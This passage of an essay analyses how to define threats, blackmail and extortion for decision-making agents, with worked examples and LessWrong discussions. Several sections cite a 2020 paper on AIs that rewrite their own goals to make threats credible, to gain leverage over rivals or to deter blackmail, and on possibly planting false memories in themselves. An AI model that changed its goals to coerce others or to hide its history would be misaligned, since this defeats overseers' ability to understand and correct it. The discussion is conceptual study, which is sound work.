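Forum writers have also proposed a graded response to unfair offers. In a game where two players divide 12 coins, a player who considers six each fair accepts an offer of five with a probability slightly below 6/7. The other player then gets slightly less than six on average, so he gains nothing by asking for seven. At the neighbour's usual volume, splitting the $15 gain evenly gives a price of $12.50, which leaves him $7.50 better off than if he kept playing. If he asked for $25, he would be $20 better off, so under this rule you would accept with a probability slightly below 37.5 percent.

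The same rule can require Bob never to pay Alice. If the fallback is $10,000 each, her fair gain is zero, and any chance of payment would give her a reason to make the threat. But if Bob accepts pressing the button as her fallback, an even split entitles her to $4,750, and her demand for $1,000 looks generous.

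## Does the other party's behaviour exist only to exploit the payer?

Alice's button is useful to her only for frightening Bob. This suggests defining a threat as an act that makes sense only if the person doing it expects the target to change its behaviour. An act worth doing anyway is part of the target's situation, and telling the target about it is a warning.

The test comes from readers trying to work out what "threat" means in *planecrash*, an online serial that Yudkowsky wrote with several co-authors. Its hero, Keltham, grew up in dath ilan, a civilization whose people coordinate much better than we do. The narration presents it as obvious that nobody would make a threat without expecting a response. Keltham thinks that if someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight back, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes. One reader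 thought this was good advice only in a society like his, where people have arranged things so that fighting back works. Another suspected that the story's distinction between threats and other acts might not make mathematical sense.

Yudkowsky used the same idea outside fiction in a 2013 comment under *Duller blackmail definitions*. Armstrong had imagined a blackmailer who holds embarrassing letters and wants only an evening's conversation in return. Yudkowsky called this formal blackmail and reasoned that if publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, the blackmailer "would not bother in the world where the blackmailee simply ignores such threats".

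Part of the idea appeared much earlier, in Ellsberg's 1959 lecture, where he observed that threats are usually costly or irrational to carry out, which makes them hard to believe. A LessWrong commenter cited a game theory textbook that includes this cost in its definitions. A threat commits you to an act that would hurt both you and the other person, while a promise commits you to an act that would help them at your own expense. If an act would hurt them but benefit you, you can't threaten it, because they will expect you to do it anyway, but you can promise not to do it.

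### Roads, repossession and suppliers

One reader illustrated the test with an interstellar highway that runs through someone's planet. Similarly, suppose a builder can run a road through a house for $80,000 or around it for $100,000. A builder who chooses the direct route isn't threatening the owner, even if the owner objects. The owner might sensibly offer $25,000 to have the road moved. Now suppose the house stands on marshy ground, so the direct route costs $120,000. A builder who still plans to go through the house is hoping the owner will pay to change the route, and would drop that plan if the owner were sure to refuse.

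Another reader had asked what it could mean for an agent to harm someone "on purpose", since a program's source code "just does stuff". The reply was that the harm is on purpose if the agent does it only because the victim would mind. You can check this by changing only what the victim cares about. The builder on the marsh would go around the house if the owner didn't mind losing it, while the other builder would still go through it. Asking whether the owner would pay gives the same result here, but not if the builder simply wants the owner to suffer.

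A commenter pointed out that someone who ignored everything that sounded like a threat would soon be homeless, because banks repossess houses when borrowers stop paying. But a bank repossesses to get its money back, and would do so even if it had no hope of influencing the borrower. Similarly, suppose evicting a tenant costs a landlord $1,500 and someone else would rent the flat for $1,000 a month. The landlord would recover the cost within two months, so a tenant who has stopped paying should believe a warning of eviction. In a town where nobody else wants the flat, eviction would cost $1,500 and bring in nothing, so the same warning would be a threat by this test. The tenant owes the same rent in both towns, so the test depends on the landlord's alternatives and not on the debt.

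The commenter who cited the textbook also gave the example of a company that tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5 percent or lose its business. Suppose the company spends $100,000 a year there. If a competitor charges $95,000, leaving saves $5,000 a year, and the supplier should be glad to find out in time to match the offer. If the best alternative costs $103,000, leaving would cost the company an extra $3,000 a year, and the ultimatum makes sense only as a way to get the discount, but the supplier would receive the same letter in either case.

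It may help to ask whether you would want the other party to think you couldn't understand them. If an armed robber would rather shoot someone who resists than leave empty-handed, a homeowner benefits from hearing the demand, because the robber would shoot a homeowner who couldn't hear it. But if the robber is afraid the neighbours will hear the shot, the robber has to lie or work up enough rage to make shooting believable. Doing this would be pointless in front of someone who clearly couldn't understand, and the robber would probably leave. Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that a threat aims to change the conditions under which someone makes a decision. The frightened robber changes them by becoming enraged, while the first robber only describes conditions that already hold.

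The distinction can produce uncomfortable results. In an example that readers discussed, bandits tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. One reader understood Yudkowsky not to classify this demand as a threat, because the bandits could profit by killing the farmers and taking all the wheat. On that reading, the farmers should give in. Another reader objected that bluffing bandits would have every reason to seem willing to kill, so the farmers would have to guess which kind they were facing. This is much more complicated than never giving in to threats.

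### Looking only at the harm

Under the test as it stands, the agent would refuse all three running demands. The distant trader gives up a unit only because it expects the agent to give one too, and Omega offers $10,000 on heads only to agents it expects to pay on tails. Bakers would also stop baking if they expected nobody to buy bread. Like anyone who makes a promise in the textbook sense, they all act in ways that make sense only if someone else responds.

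One repair is to look only at the harmful part of the other party's behaviour and ask whether it would still exist if the other party knew that the agent would never pay. If it would not, the demand is extortion. If it would, or if there is no harmful part, the agent can treat the other party's behaviour as given and choose the best policy. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* similarly suggests imagining that the other party doesn't think the agent responds to incentives, but the repair specifies that the imagined agent never pays.

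| Case | What the other party does only for expected payers | Harmful to the agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pays $10,000 on heads | No | Not extortion |
| Trade | Gives a unit worth 3 to the agent | No | Not extortion |
| Extortion | Makes a demand backed by $1,000 of harm | Yes | Extortion |

If the coin lands tails and the agent refuses to pay, it keeps its $100 and Omega leaves. The request itself does no harm, so the agent can classify the mugging correctly without judging it from the perspective it had before the coin toss, as it also could with wedrifid's best-alternative test.

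The repair also works for the coin games that caused problems for the chance-based test. The agent can accept a mugging that Omega offers only to payers, because it loses nothing by refusing to pay on tails. The harmful coin game is extortion if the other party plays it only with agents it expects to pay, but not if it plays it with everyone.

The repaired test also makes haggling easier to classify. Christiano's test couldn't distinguish a seller who asked for an extra $20 from one who demanded it for not slashing the buyer's tyres. Under the repaired test, only the second is an extortioner, because losing a sale leaves the buyer no worse off than before meeting the seller.

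The agent may have to consider what other people did before the demand was made. A LessWrong commenter described a plot from the television series *24* in which the president's ex-wife has evidence that would ruin him. Releasing it would get her into even worse trouble, so she can't credibly threaten him herself. She sells it to his election opponent, who tells the president to withdraw from the race. The opponent will gain by publishing the evidence if the president stays in, so the demand, taken alone, is only a warning.

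But the ex-wife sold the evidence because she expected the president to withdraw, which would leave the candidate with no reason to publish it. Another commenter pointed out that she would not have sold it if she had expected him to refuse, because publication would have sent her to prison. So the danger to the president existed only because he was likely to give in, even though nobody made a threat they would regret carrying out. Under the repaired test, this counts as extortion if the president applies the test to the whole chain of events and not just to the candidate.

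Applying the test to a whole chain can also make innocent lenders look like extortioners, since a bank that expected a borrower never to repay would not have made the loan and would have nothing to enforce. Repossession harms the borrower compared with keeping the house, but much less compared with never having received the loan. The repaired test therefore still needs a baseline for what counts as harm.

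### The Countess and the Baron

Armstrong tried out a similar definition in a comic story about two lovers, a Baron and a Countess. By this definition, the Baron is blackmailing the Countess if his action is bad for him in itself, makes sense only if it forces her to do something that benefits him, and is something she would prefer he couldn't do. He starts by giving their love letters to an acolyte, with orders to publish them unless she hands over a priceless vase. This is clearly blackmail, since publication would embarrass them both.

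Then the Countess acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, and the Baron hurries to buy the right one to sell to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it, and she would rather buy it directly from the shop, so the purchase counts as blackmail. The same is true when he stops the sandal from going to charity. After a puppy chews it up, he pays the god Hephaestus to make a replacement, which leaves Hephaestus too busy to make one for the Countess. This also counts as blackmail. The Baron has now spent 19.98 pieces of silver and resolves to accept no less than 20. Even that fits the definition, though most people would allow a seller to insist on covering his costs. By the end, he is wondering whether to give her the sandal as a present, which raises the question of whether deciding against it would be blackmail too.

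The repaired test does somewhat better. If the Countess could otherwise have bought the sandal herself, the Baron's purchase harms her, and he would not have made it if he had known that she would never pay him. The test therefore counts it as extortion, which seems harsh but not absurd. A commenter who denied that this was blackmail compared it to "forestalling" and "engrossing", old offences in English law that involved buying up goods to profit from controlling the supply. If she could never have found the shop, neither the Baron's purchase nor his minimum price harms her, and he is an ordinary dealer.

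*Duller blackmail definitions* gives a simpler example. I own something I value at £9 and you value at £1,000, and I commit to refusing any offer of £10 or less. If you offer £9.50, refusing costs me 50p, so my commitment makes sense only if it gets you to offer more. Formally, this looks just like threatening to publish the letters. If I paid £500 for the object, refusing low offers feels reasonable, even though what I paid doesn't change what either of us can gain now.

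### Refusals, punishments and ignoring threats

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10. The other can accept the proposal or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who rejects an offer of $4 gives up $4 to deprive the proposer of $6, which makes sense only if it leads to better offers. Under the original test, this is a threat, and so is any statement about when you would walk away from a deal that benefits you.

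Under the repaired test, the rejection is harmless if the proposer would have had nothing without the game. But if the two players earned the $10 by working together, the rejection harms the proposer, who has worked for nothing. Armstrong made a more general objection in the comments on *Duller blackmail definitions*. He argued that committing to reject an offer leaves the other side worse off than if you had made no commitment, so he thought it differed from blackmail more in degree than in kind.

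Criminal punishment also fits the definition of a threat, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions prosecution as a "legitimate" threat that blurs the line between extortion and trade. Dath ilan tries to avoid the problem by imposing only penalties that its government would want to impose even if they deterred no one. For example, it exiles murderers because this protects everyone else. In Golarion, the harsher world where Keltham ends up, the authorities crucify people who don't pay their taxes. A reader observed that the authorities would gain nothing from this if it didn't frighten others into paying.

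However, few real legal systems could manage with dath ilan's penalties alone. Another reader recalled a passage in which a theft victim spends more on tracking down the thief than the stolen shirt is worth. This makes sense only if it discourages other thieves. In a separate discussion, one commenter argued that threats of punishment wouldn't work on a society of smarter people. Another replied that a smart person in our society still shouldn't ignore such threats, because the state has good reason to punish that person as an example to others.

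Examples like this are a problem for the repaired test. A government that expects a tax evader never to pay might crucify him anyway to frighten his neighbours, and Armstrong's extortioner punishes a stubborn target for the same reason. In both cases the harm happens even though the victim is sure to refuse, so the test counts neither as extortion. We could ask instead whether the harm would happen if everyone were sure to refuse. That test would count the extortioner's punishment as extortion, but it would also count any punishment a government carries out only to deter others.

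*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 post by Yudkowsky, quotes the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxes depend on holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky writes that he first took this to mean that government is violence, but now sees an important distinction between two kinds of violence. The purpose test can't make this distinction for taxes, because a penalty for not paying them has little point unless it makes people pay.

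Refusing threats also seems to be a threat. In the running case, refusing a live demand costs the target an extra $900, and it is a sensible policy only because it discourages threateners. Under the original test, a threatener could dismiss the target's refusal for the same reason the target dismisses the threat. The repaired test distinguishes the refusal from the threat because refusing does the threatener no harm. A threatener that is refused can leave with everything it had, and loses $50 only if it chooses to carry out the threat.

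In *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, Armstrong describes a case where the harm is harder to assign. Two siblings live in the desert with their mother, who will die unless one of them stays to shade her. Both want her to live, but both would also like to leave for Olympus. One slips away first, knowing the other will then feel forced to stay. If the mother's survival is worth 100 to each sibling and life on Olympus is worth 20, the one who leaves gets 120 and the one who stays gets 100.

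The first sibling would not have left without expecting the other to stay, because saving their mother is worth more than Olympus. Leaving also takes away the other's chance to leave, so by the repaired test it is extortion. But somebody has to stay, and if the second sibling had left first, that would have been extortion too. Armstrong adds that he would happily leave if his sibling were a rock, since a rock would shade their mother anyway. The departure therefore looks innocent if we imagine a rock in the other sibling's place, but like extortion if we imagine someone who would leave no matter what.

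### Holding out for a fair share

One reply to these objections is that an act is a threat only if it seeks more than a fair share. A reader of *planecrash* interpreted a threat as an attempt to get more than people could get if everyone coordinated rationally, at someone else's expense. A policy of rejecting less than half of the $10 isn't a threat, because the person would still accept an even split. A policy of ignoring threats isn't one either, because it leaves both sides free to reach the best outcome they could coordinate on. The reader found both policies too rigid and preferred rejecting unfair demands with some probability. One of the siblings could leave without making a threat by agreeing to take turns, or by sending home half of what Olympus was worth.

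A comment under *Duller blackmail definitions* applies the idea to the letters. Suppose publication would cost the Baron £1,000 and the Countess £5,000. Destroying the letters then saves £6,000, which we can treat like the gains from a trade. The commenter thought a natural way to divide these gains was for the Baron to destroy the letters and ask for nothing, so that he saves £1,000 and she saves £5,000. If he also demands £2,000, he is asking for more than his share, and she can refuse for the same reason she would refuse an unfair price.

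But £2,000 is what he would receive if they divided the £6,000 equally, since each would then be £3,000 better off than if he published. The reply works only if the fair outcome is the one where each keeps their own savings. The commenter called this outcome a Schelling point, meaning one that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. It does stand out, probably because most people already think the Baron shouldn't publish the letters.

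In the same discussion, wedrifid suggested, about two-thirds seriously, that calling something extortion is how deciding to reject an offer in an ultimatum game feels from the inside. Nesov, who had a similar hypothesis in 2010, found this explanation satisfactory. However, it explains the feeling better than it helps an agent decide which offers to reject.

People can disagree about fairness even when nobody is making threats. In a game in *planecrash*, two children solve a puzzle together and win 12 sweets, but one may have to work harder than the other. Suppose it would take three sweets to make up for Aylick's effort and one to make up for Brogue's. Splitting the prize in proportion to effort gives her nine and him three. Ignoring effort gives them six each. One reader preferred to compensate each child for their effort first and split the remaining eight sweets equally, which gives Aylick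 seven and Brogue five. If fairness determines what counts as a threat, Aylick is making a threat by insisting on seven if effort is ignored, but not under the other two rules.

Armstrong imagined a case with much higher stakes, in which someone owns a device that could save your civilization and has committed to refusing any price below 99.9 percent of everything your civilization is worth. Your civilization would have died without the device, so the seller does no harm, and this is an offer under the repaired test. Yudkowsky saw it as a problem of dividing the gains from trade, which still had no general solution. He wasn't sure whether it would be the same problem as blackmail in a finished theory.

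A LessWrong post about the story's approach to threats points out that a definition of fairness can take bargaining power into account or ignore it. It may be fair for someone powerless to get nothing if only bargaining power matters, but they should get the same share as anyone else if it doesn't matter at all. Another commenter imagined a silk merchant meeting a series of highwaymen, each able to burn the whole cargo. A merchant who considers an even split fair has only an eighth of the silk left after meeting three of them. In the running extortion case, even one dollar is too much for the threatener to demand if its power to do $1,000 of harm gives it no claim. If that power does give it a claim, $100 may be less than its fair share, and a target that refuses to pay is the one asking for too much.

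## What if the threatener wants to carry out the harm?

Most of the tests so far work because the threatener would rather not do the harm. In the running case it loses $50 by carrying out the threat, so it leaves a known refuser alone. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* was considering the idea that blackmailers lower their own payoff in order to lower yours, and imagined a crazy person who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone. This man would benefit from blowing up the car, yet he is surely blackmailing you.

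The man threatening to blow up your car is a *sincere threatener*, meaning that he prefers carrying out the harm to leaving alone a target who doesn't pay. He is also a natural threatener, because he would like explosions even if nobody had ever paid him to refrain. Suppose the car is worth $30,000 to you, and blowing it up is worth $2,000 to him after the cost of the dynamite.

| Test | What it compares | Verdict |
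|---|---|---|
| Christiano's test | If he expects refusal, you lose $30,000; if he expects payment, you lose $10,000 | Trade |
| Never modelled | He would have blown up the car without thinking about your response | Trade |
| Chance | Your willingness to pay does not put the car in more danger | Treat as bad luck |
| Gains for both sides | Compared with an explosion, you gain $20,000 and he gains $8,000 | Trade |
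| Best alternative | Without a deal, the explosion is his best option | Not a threat |
| Purpose | He would do the harm even if you were sure never to pay | Warning |
| Regretting the encounter | You would have lost nothing if you had never met him | Extortion |
| Rights | He has no right to destroy your car | Extortion |

Armstrong's third condition for extortion leaves him out too. Most people would agree with the last two rows of the table.

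The other rows are a better guide for an agent choosing a policy. The man comes for the car whatever the owner's policy, so refusing deters nobody and costs $30,000 a visit, while paying costs $10,000. The owner can call him an extortionist, give his name to the police and still pay him without contradiction. Similarly, a target that cares about forests can treat the distant party that has always burned them as offering an acausal trade.

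However, a sincere desire to cause harm may explain only a few of someone's demands. Suppose the man has enough dynamite for one car and visits twenty owners, asking each for $10,000. He is sincere every time, since he would happily blow up any of the cars. If all the owners refuse, one of them loses $30,000, whereas if they all pay, they lose $200,000 between them. An owner who expects the other nineteen to pay should pay too, because otherwise the man will blow up their car. But if all the owners reason the same way, they do better to refuse. The man's love of explosions explains the danger to one car, but he made the other nineteen demands because owners pay.

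It can also matter what exactly the threatener enjoys. The man with the dynamite might be just as happy with a car from the scrapyard, which is much cheaper than $10,000. A sadist wants the owner to suffer and would have no interest in a car that nobody minded losing. Neither is making a threat under the purpose test, but a target may be able to divert the sadist. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips and expects to meet hostile agents. It openly changes its goals so that green paperclips become terrible to it. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

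Natural sadists seem to exist, but they are hard to identify. One questionnaire for sadism includes the statement "I have humiliated others to keep them in line". Someone who humiliated people only to make them obey, and took no pleasure in it, could truthfully agree.

### Acquiring a taste for harm

If targets give in to threateners who want to carry out the harm, other parties have a reason to start wanting to carry it out too. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* pointed this out in 2010, in reply to the proposal that the default is what the other party would do if you didn't respond to incentives. The commenter wrote that under this definition, people gain by making themselves a little sadistic, "so that their threats can look like offers".

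The threatener in the running example loses $50 if it does the harm. If it gives itself a taste for harm worth $60 to it, harming a target that won't pay leaves it $10 better off by its new preferences. It therefore passes the best-alternative test and also the purpose test, because it would do the harm with no hope of payment. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, pressing the button that ruins Bob costs Alice $500. To pass the same tests, she would need to value ruining him at a little more than $500.

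A *manufactured threatener* sincerely wants to carry out the harm, but it came to want this because someone expected targets to give in. It may have changed its own preferences, or a maker may have built it as a successor that wants to do the harm. A maker can get much the same result by sending an agent with orders to do the harm and no authority to change them. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of acausal threats wondered whether a blackmailer needed to do any of this, or could just act as if it had.

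Miller and colleagues discuss when an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like a human's, would rewrite its own goals in this way. They give three conditions: the AI expects the change to make it better off by its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its goals. If others could see that an AI had come to hate leaving threats unfulfilled, they would believe even threats that would set back its other goals if carried out. Miller and colleagues credit the basic idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI might deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would set back its other goals.

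But a threatener that acquires a taste for harm will attack the refusers that an ordinary threatener would leave alone. Judged by its old preferences, the changed threatener gains $100 from each target who pays and loses $50 on each who refuses. If it will meet many targets, acquiring the taste is worthwhile only if more than a third of them pay.

The 2010 commenter also argued that the target can assume the other party wouldn't have made itself sadistic unless it had expected the target to respond to incentives. So the threat only looks like an offer, and the target can trace it back to the threatener's expectation of payment. The comment then ends with "etc. etc.", presumably because the threatener could foresee this answer too.

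Whether this answer works depends on whose expectations the target considers. Suppose the threatener already has its taste for harm. If it expects the target to refuse, it does $1,000 of harm, and if it expects payment, the target loses only $100, so the demand looks like trade under Christiano's test. But if the agent had expected a refusal when it was deciding whether to acquire the taste, it would not have acquired it, and the target would have lost nothing. The demand therefore counts as extortion when the same test is applied to that earlier agent.

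### Looking past the present agent

In a 2024 LessWrong discussion of his post about how to respond to threats, Mikhail Samin agreed with the commenter who had brought up repossessed houses that someone who acts in their own interest, and not to influence you, isn't threatening you. But he added that it is still a threat if an earlier agent, which did not itself want the harm, tried to change what you do by shaping the present one to want it.

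This is the ancestry rule. The target asks whether whoever gave the agent making the demand its preferences did so to get targets to pay. Under this rule, the man with the dynamite counts as natural unless someone taught him to love explosions as a way of raising money, while the threatener that gave itself a $60 taste for harm counts as an extortioner.

Samin's own example was rent. Tenants pay because the landlord would otherwise evict them and let the flat to someone else, and because they are sure he hasn't changed himself to make that threat credible. In the town where nobody else wants the flat, a landlord might train himself to enjoy evictions. His warnings would then be honest, but he would fail the ancestry rule.

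The rule also covers delegated threats. A participant in the discussion suggested that an agent that didn't want to make itself immovable could send an immovable representative instead. Their everyday example was customer service staff who can keep their jobs only by sending unhappy customers away with nothing and never referring the call upwards. Suppose a company owes you $40 and the clerk has no power to refund it. The clerk is telling the truth when they say that arguing with them is pointless. But the company chose clerks without that power because customers give up, so you have to respond to the refusal as the company's.

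Samin replied that a clever agent doesn't need a representative to do this, because it can negotiate as if it could accept only certain terms. That may be true of agents whose policies others can predict. But when others can't see an agent's policy, a representative who visibly has no choice is more convincing. Another LessWrong commenter described how a Cold War government might do this by appointing officers who really would launch a retaliatory strike. It would test them with drills they believed to be real, remove any who didn't fire, even if holding back was the right decision, and let the enemy verify all this. No officer has to acquire a new taste, because the government keeps only those who already have the right disposition.

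Another participant in the 2024 discussion proposed a simpler test, which asks whether an agent stands to benefit if you give in. An agent that turns itself into a rock for a single encounter and collects the money afterwards still counts. So does one that sends a minion, in which case you should reason about the sender. The test doesn't require knowing why anyone acquired their preferences, but it can't replace the ancestry rule, because the man with the dynamite also benefits when you pay him.

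### The boulder in the road

In his post, Samin advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if nothing you do seems to affect it. He argued that people will throw far fewer stones at you if you respond to what the other player does and ignore what is going on inside it. He also advised refusing when you know nothing about the other side's payoffs.

Wei Dai answered with a puzzle. If you are driving and a boulder rolls towards your car, surely you swerve, even though you know nothing about its payoffs and it certainly won't respond to your policy. You would also swerve for a charging animal too stupid to model your thoughts. But if you give way to things that can't reason about you, other agents have an incentive to look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling anyone in detail.

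The first answer was that by "stone" Samin meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs you know. This removes the conflict with the advice about unknown payoffs, but not the incentive to become a stone.

Samin's second answer dealt with the incentive. An agent that chooses the best policy swerves for a boulder only if swerving doesn't bring more boulders. It therefore swerves for natural boulders, which gravity sent down the hill, but not for anything that became a boulder because it expected drivers to swerve. According to Samin, this applies even if the boulder's maker wasn't thinking of you in particular and only expected agents in general to swerve.

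This seems too broad. Suppose a maker creates a threatener because it expects half of a thousand targets to pay, well above the third it needs. If one target's decision is unconnected to anyone else's, its refusal would only reduce the expected number of payers from 500 to 499. The maker would go ahead anyway, and the refuser would lose $1,000 instead of $100. As with the couples and the photographer, refusing makes sense for targets whose decisions are linked closely enough to bring the number of payers below a third. That may well be true of the agents Samin was writing about, which all follow the same kind of decision theory.

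In 2010, a commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggested refusing blackmail only from someone who can accurately model you, which would settle Wei Dai's case of the animal. The commenter saw that a blackmailer could get round this rule by pretending to be less intelligent. Someone else replied that you can use such a rule with imperfect knowledge of blackmailers, as long as you're aware that they have reason to deceive you. But even without deception, the rule fails if someone who can model you sends a threatener that can't, such as a bull trained to charge at travellers.

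If some agents can really turn into animals and you can't tell them apart from real animals, Samin suggested sometimes using a tranquillizer gun on whatever is charging at you. If you do this often enough, it stops being worthwhile for agents to turn into animals.

### Poison frogs, false memories and absent makers

The ancestry rule is easiest to apply when somebody planned the threat, but nature can produce the same result without a planner. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* gave the example of poison arrow frogs. Making poison presumably uses some of the frog's resources, and the poison does the frog no direct good. It exists only to harm animals that don't leave the frog alone. Frogs are poisonous because predators back down, but no frog ever decided to become poisonous, so someone applying the rule would find no scheming ancestor.

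The rule could cover frogs if it applied to any harm that exists because targets give way, whether or not anyone intended this. But then it would cover too much. Human anger may also have evolved because people gave in to those who were willing to suffer losses for revenge. If so, every furious drunk who demands your seat in a bar is a manufactured threatener, produced by evolution. He will still hit you if you refuse, because your refusal won't change how humans evolved.

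Selection can matter more over a shorter period. Suppose there are 100 natural sincere threateners, each of which makes one demand per round. Their numbers grow by 10 percent after a round in which targets pay, because they can use the money to make copies of themselves, and shrink by 5 percent after a round in which targets refuse. Paying costs the targets $10,000 in the first round, and refusing costs them $100,000. Paying remains cheaper in total for 29 rounds. After 30 rounds, paying has cost about $1.64 million and refusing about $1.57 million, and the gap then grows quickly. None of these threateners came to want the harm as a way to get money, and each would do it anyway. But most of those alive after 30 rounds of payment would not exist if the targets had refused from the start.

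Miller and colleagues describe a harsher kind of selection, in which many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive. Any AI that gives a little more weight to influencing its rivals gains a small advantage, and those that fall behind die. Eventually the survivors care about almost nothing else. A surviving AI might have kept its original goals if its rivals had agreed to do the same. A target that looked at the AI's history would see that it had changed its goals deliberately, but also that the AIs that declined to do so had died.

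Sometimes a threatener deliberately acquired its desire to cause harm, but for reasons unrelated to the target. In another of the paper's examples, an AI that likes paperclips and one that likes thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts the other's goal alongside its own. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. Judging by their mixed goals, they decide that agreeing is worthwhile. The AI that originally wanted paperclips now wants to destroy them, although it agreed to every step. Suppose it then offers to spare somebody's paperclips for a fee. Its original self would be appalled, but it did not change in order to collect fees, so as far as this target is concerned, it is as natural a threatener as the man with the dynamite.

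To tell such cases apart, the target has to know the threatener's history, and threateners have reason to hide it. The paper suggests that AIs might prove what they want by showing each other their code, or by letting a program read the code and reveal only their goals. That would make a threat more credible, but it wouldn't help the target apply the ancestry rule, because natural and manufactured threateners can have the same goals and even the same code.

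The threatener may not know its own history either. In the story that opens the paper, an AI that has changed its goals worries that its former self gave it false memories and hid a virus that will restore its old goals. A former self that wanted to extort people could also have used false memories to make its successor believe, and honestly say, that it had always enjoyed causing harm.

Natural threateners would want to prove their history if they could, since targets would then be more willing to pay them. The paper discusses this kind of process, called unravelling, in connection with honesty. Once those with good news can reveal it, others take silence as a sign of bad news, so a threatener that could show its records and didn't would probably be manufactured. Records that a maker can't fake are hard to find, though. A history of doing harm without asking for money would be good evidence,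 but a maker could create one. At $50 an attack, the threatener in the running example could stage two unpaid attacks for what it would earn from one target.

Suppose the maker built a successor that enjoys harm and collects payments for itself, and then died a million years ago. Refusing cannot punish the maker or deter it from trying again. By Gauthier's rule the target should pay, as in the running case. An updateless target should still refuse if the maker decided whether to build the successor by predicting what this target would do, just as it refuses the researcher in Retro Blackmail who works from an old copy of its code. If the maker never considered this target or anyone who reasons like it, the successor is like the boulder, because the target's way of reasoning had no effect on whether it was built.

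The participant who asked who stands to benefit also considered an agent that permanently disables itself and whose only aim is to make you pay. In their view, either something else sent the agent as its minion, or the agent is a feature of a universe that was hostile to you from the start. In the second case, they suggested treating nature itself as an adversary. If that means refusing to pay, the suggestion is strange, because boulders keep falling whether or not people swerve to avoid them.

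### Counting natural and manufactured threateners

A target that can't tell the two kinds apart must use the same policy for both. Let *s* be the number of natural sincere threateners it will meet whatever its policy. Let *m* be the number of threateners that makers would manufacture if they expected the target to pay. Assume the makers forecast perfectly, and each threatener demands $100 and can do $1,000 of harm.

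Suppose there are *s* natural threateners, and *m* manufactured ones who appear only if the policy is to pay. Paying then costs $100(*s* + *m*) and refusing costs $1,000*s*, so refusing is better when *m* is greater than 9*s*. With one natural threatener and five manufactured ones, paying costs $600 and refusing costs $1,000. With twenty manufactured ones, paying costs $2,100 and refusing still costs $1,000.

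For a demand of D and a harm of H, refusing is better when *m*/*s* is greater than (H − D)/D. Natural threateners take the place of the mistaken forecasts in ordinary extortion, since they are the ones that harm refusers. Suppose swerving costs a driver $200 and hitting a boulder costs $100,000. Ignoring boulders would be better only if swerving attracted more than 499 extra boulders for every natural one. The twenty car owners should refuse as a group, because their ratio only has to be greater than 2 and there are nineteen extra demands for each car in real danger.

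The target has trouble estimating *m*, because manufactured threateners never appear if it refuses. Every sincere threatener it meets is then natural, and each refusal costs it $900 more than paying would have. After many such encounters, a target that refuses might conclude that manufactured threateners don't exist and start paying, which would cause them to appear.

Suppose the target has a test that passes nine natural threateners in ten, but also one manufactured threatener in ten. It pays those that pass and refuses the rest. If the same *m* manufactured threateners came anyway, this policy would be much worse than paying everyone. They are sincere, so those that fail the test would do the harm, and each manufactured threatener would cost the target $910 on average instead of $100.

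The test is useful only because it discourages makers. Suppose each maker judges the results by the old preferences, so it gains $100 if the target pays and loses $50 if the threatener has to do the harm. With a one-in-ten chance of payment, the maker would lose $35 on average, so it doesn't create the threatener. The target then meets only natural threateners, which cost it an average of 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190 each.

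| Policy | Do manufactured threateners appear? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | Yes | $100*s* + $100*m* |
| Refuse everyone | No | $1,000*s* |
| Pay those that pass the test | No | $190*s* |
| Pay slightly fewer than one in three, at random | No | About $700*s* |

Using the test is always better than refusing everyone, and it is better than paying everyone when *m* is greater than 0.9*s*. The test doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must pass fewer than a third of manufactured threateners. If it passes 40 percent of them, a maker gains $10 on average and goes ahead. Each manufactured threatener then costs the target $640, and paying everyone would be better for the target than using such a test.

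A poor test can still help if the target sometimes refuses a threatener that passes. Samin similarly recommended giving in with a probability low enough that making the threat isn't worthwhile. With the 40 percent test, the target could pay slightly fewer than five in six of the threateners that pass. A maker's chance of payment then falls just below one third, so no one manufactures threateners. The target pays about three-quarters of the natural ones, at an average cost of about $325 each.

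The last row of the table shows that random payment helps even if the target can't tell natural threateners from manufactured ones at all. Paying slightly fewer than one in three costs about $700 per natural threatener and deters the manufactured ones. This is always better than refusing everyone, and better than paying everyone when *m* is greater than about 6*s*. The threshold of *m* > 9*s* therefore applies only if the target must either always pay or always refuse.

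An agent can commit itself so firmly that it can't use any of these intermediate policies. The AI in Miller and colleagues' story makes itself feel enormous distress if it ever gives in to blackmail, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know this. This keeps manufactured threateners away, but the AI also suffers the full $1,000 of harm from every natural threatener whose demand it counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues admit that such an aversion would not be easy to write into an AI's goals, because the AI should still be willing, for example, to bribe some of its enemies to become allies and to pay $3.95 to a barista who would otherwise withhold a latte.

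The intermediate policies also work only if the maker loses something when a target refuses. A maker that doesn't care what resources its successor uses to do harm loses nothing from a refusal, so any chance of payment makes the successor worth creating, unless building it takes a lot of resources. Against such makers, the target has to refuse everyone or find a test that no manufactured threatener can pass. If a maker creates its threatener without regard to any forecast, the target will meet that threatener under any policy, so the threatener belongs in *s* and the target has more reason to pay.

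## Can the threatener use the same reasoning against the target?

A target that refuses every demand is counting on threateners to notice and give up. A threatener can likewise count on targets to notice its policy and pay. If it will make its demand, and do the harm if refused, whatever the target's policy, a target that notices this loses $1,000 by refusing and only $100 by paying. Each side gains if the other adjusts to its policy, but if neither adjusts, the target refuses and the threatener does the harm.

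### Two stable outcomes

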